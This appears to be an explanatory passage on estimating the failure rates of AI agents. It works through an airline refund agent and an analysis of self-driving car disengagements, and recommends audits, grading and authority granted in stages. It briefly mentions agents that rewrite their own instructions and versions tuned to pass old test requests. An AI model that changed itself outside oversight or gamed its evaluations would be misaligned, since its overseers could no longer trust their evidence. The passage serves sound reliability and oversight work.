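Stress tests can find a fault with far fewer requests than random testing. Suppose refunds for multi-airline itineraries during a booking-system outage make up 0.5% of requests, and the agent gets 20% of them wrong. Random testing would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. If engineers recreated those conditions, 14 requests would give the same chance.

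To estimate the agent's failure rate in service, the airline has to multiply the 20% by how often those conditions arise, which gives 0.1% here, and do the same for every other condition. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that stress tests could reveal much about software reliability, and saw them mainly as a way to find bugs. A bridge that survives twice its normal load will probably survive the normal one, but software has no comparable scale of stress, and an agent that copes with a total outage may still mishandle a single missing digit. For an agent, the multiplication is reasonable if the airline knows from its logs how common each condition is, but it doesn't cover conditions that the airline didn't test.

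### Counting failures in use

Testing continues after deployment because customers send requests that no test included. To calculate a failure rate, the operator has to count successful runs as well as failures. Public incident reports almost never include the number of successful runs. If the operator's records also show the software version and each repair, the operator can treat a repair as an experiment and compare the failure rate before and after it, as Pan and colleagues recommend.

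They demonstrate the method on 479 disengagements by self-driving cars in California, using the mileage that companies had to report. Their model assumes that each company's expected disengagements in a month are proportional to the miles driven, and that the rate per mile changes by a constant percentage each month. The miles in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | Dispersion (φ) |
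|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 | −2% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 | −7% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 | −14% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +1% | 1.12 |

The last column measures clustering. For each month, Pan and colleagues square the difference between the actual and expected number of disengagements and divide by the expected number. They add up the results and divide the total by the number of months minus the number of quantities the model estimates. The result, φ, is about 1 if disengagements are independent. If they come in clusters, φ is larger, and the margin of error grows by a factor of √φ.

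With this correction, Waymo's apparent improvement could have been chance. The standard error rises from 1.1 points to 1.6 (1.1 × √2.03), which is too large to distinguish a monthly fall of 2.1% from zero. Pan and colleagues say it is more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress. Pony AI's disengagements were even more clustered, but its rate fell so fast that the improvement remains clear. The correction doesn't explain the clusters, which could come from new routes or changes to the fleet.

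An airline can calculate φ from weekly failure counts. Suppose its agent handles the same number of refunds each week and fails 1, 0, 9, 1, 0 and 1 times over six weeks. The average is 2, and φ is 6. Like the design effect, φ measures how much to discount the data. These 12 failures are about as informative as two independent ones, so the calm weeks after the bad one are weak evidence that the agent has improved. The airline should find out what the nine failures had in common.

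### Why evidence expires

When the airline changes the model, the prompt, the policy documents or a tool, its earlier runs are evidence about a system it no longer uses. A new model may be better on average but misread one kind of ticket that the old model handled correctly. After a change to one tool, the airline may need to retest only the tasks that use it, but a new model could affect every task.

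Frequent model changes limit how low a failure rate an airline can claim. If it handles 500 refunds a day and changes the model every two weeks, each version completes 7,000 runs. Even if staff grade every run and find no failures, the airline can claim only that the failure rate is below about 0.04%, and it can't claim that until the day it replaces the version.

Evidence can also become outdated when the airline changes nothing, because its customers or a supplier's data change. Running a fixed set of known cases every day can reveal a change in the model or its tools, but not in what customers ask for, so the airline also has to audit a random sample of real runs. If it audited 100 runs a day, it would have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure within three days if the failure rate rose to 1%, but it would need 60 days for the same chance if the rate rose to only 0.05%.

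An agent that stores memories or rewrites its own instructions changes without anyone deciding to update it. Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change as a repair with its own version number, to be tested independently before the agent relies on it.

### Giving an agent authority in stages

An airline has to use the agent to collect evidence about real use, but it can keep the harm from early failures small. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting the agent at first to tasks that a person confirms, and blocking irreversible actions until field use has shown that the controls work.

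Suppose the airline has set the failure limits below based on what each kind of failure would cost. Before each step, staff grade runs in which the agent proposes the action but can't yet carry it out alone. At 4 minutes per run, ten employees can grade 1,200 runs a day.

| Authority the agent would gain | Failure limit | Clean runs needed | Such requests per day | Days of grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
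| Draft refunds for staff to approve | 5% | 60 | 10,000 | Less than 1 |
| Pay refunds of up to $50 alone | 1% | 300 | 6,000 | Less than 1 |
| Pay refunds of up to $500 alone | 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2.5 |
| Cancel single tickets alone | 0.01% | 30,000 | 500 | 60 |

The number of days needed is the number of clean runs divided by daily requests or daily grading capacity, whichever is smaller. For refunds, grading is the bottleneck, so a busier airline wouldn't finish sooner unless it hired more graders. For cancellations, the airline has to wait for enough customers to ask to cancel.

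These are minimum times. If graders catch only half the failures, each stage needs twice as many runs, and the last takes 120 days. Graders who see the agent's answer first may well catch that few, so in the early stages staff should work out each refund before seeing the agent's answer. Four weeks would be a more sensible minimum for the short stages, even though the sample-size rule doesn't require it. Two and a half days of refunds might not include a storm, a change in fares or the end of a month, and failures from such causes come in clusters.

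Some kinds of authority should never be on the list. The limit given earlier for an action that could lose $5 million was one failure in 800,000, so the airline would need 2.4 million runs without a failure before the agent could cancel whole flights alone. At one cancellation a week, that would take about 46,000 years. Simulated cancellations would be quicker, but few people would trust a simulation to measure such a rare failure accurately.

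The agent should also lose the authority that depended on the old evidence if an audit finds more failures than the limit allows or if the airline changes the model. An airline that changed its model every month would therefore never finish the 60-day stage for cancellations.

The airline can shorten the wait by keeping the graded requests and running the new version on them in simulation. Where the new version leaves the records exactly as the old one did and follows the same required steps, the old grade still applies. If the two versions differ on 50 of 30,000 requests, staff need to grade only those 50, which takes one person less than half a day. The airline would still need some new requests, because engineers may have adjusted the new version to do well on the old ones.
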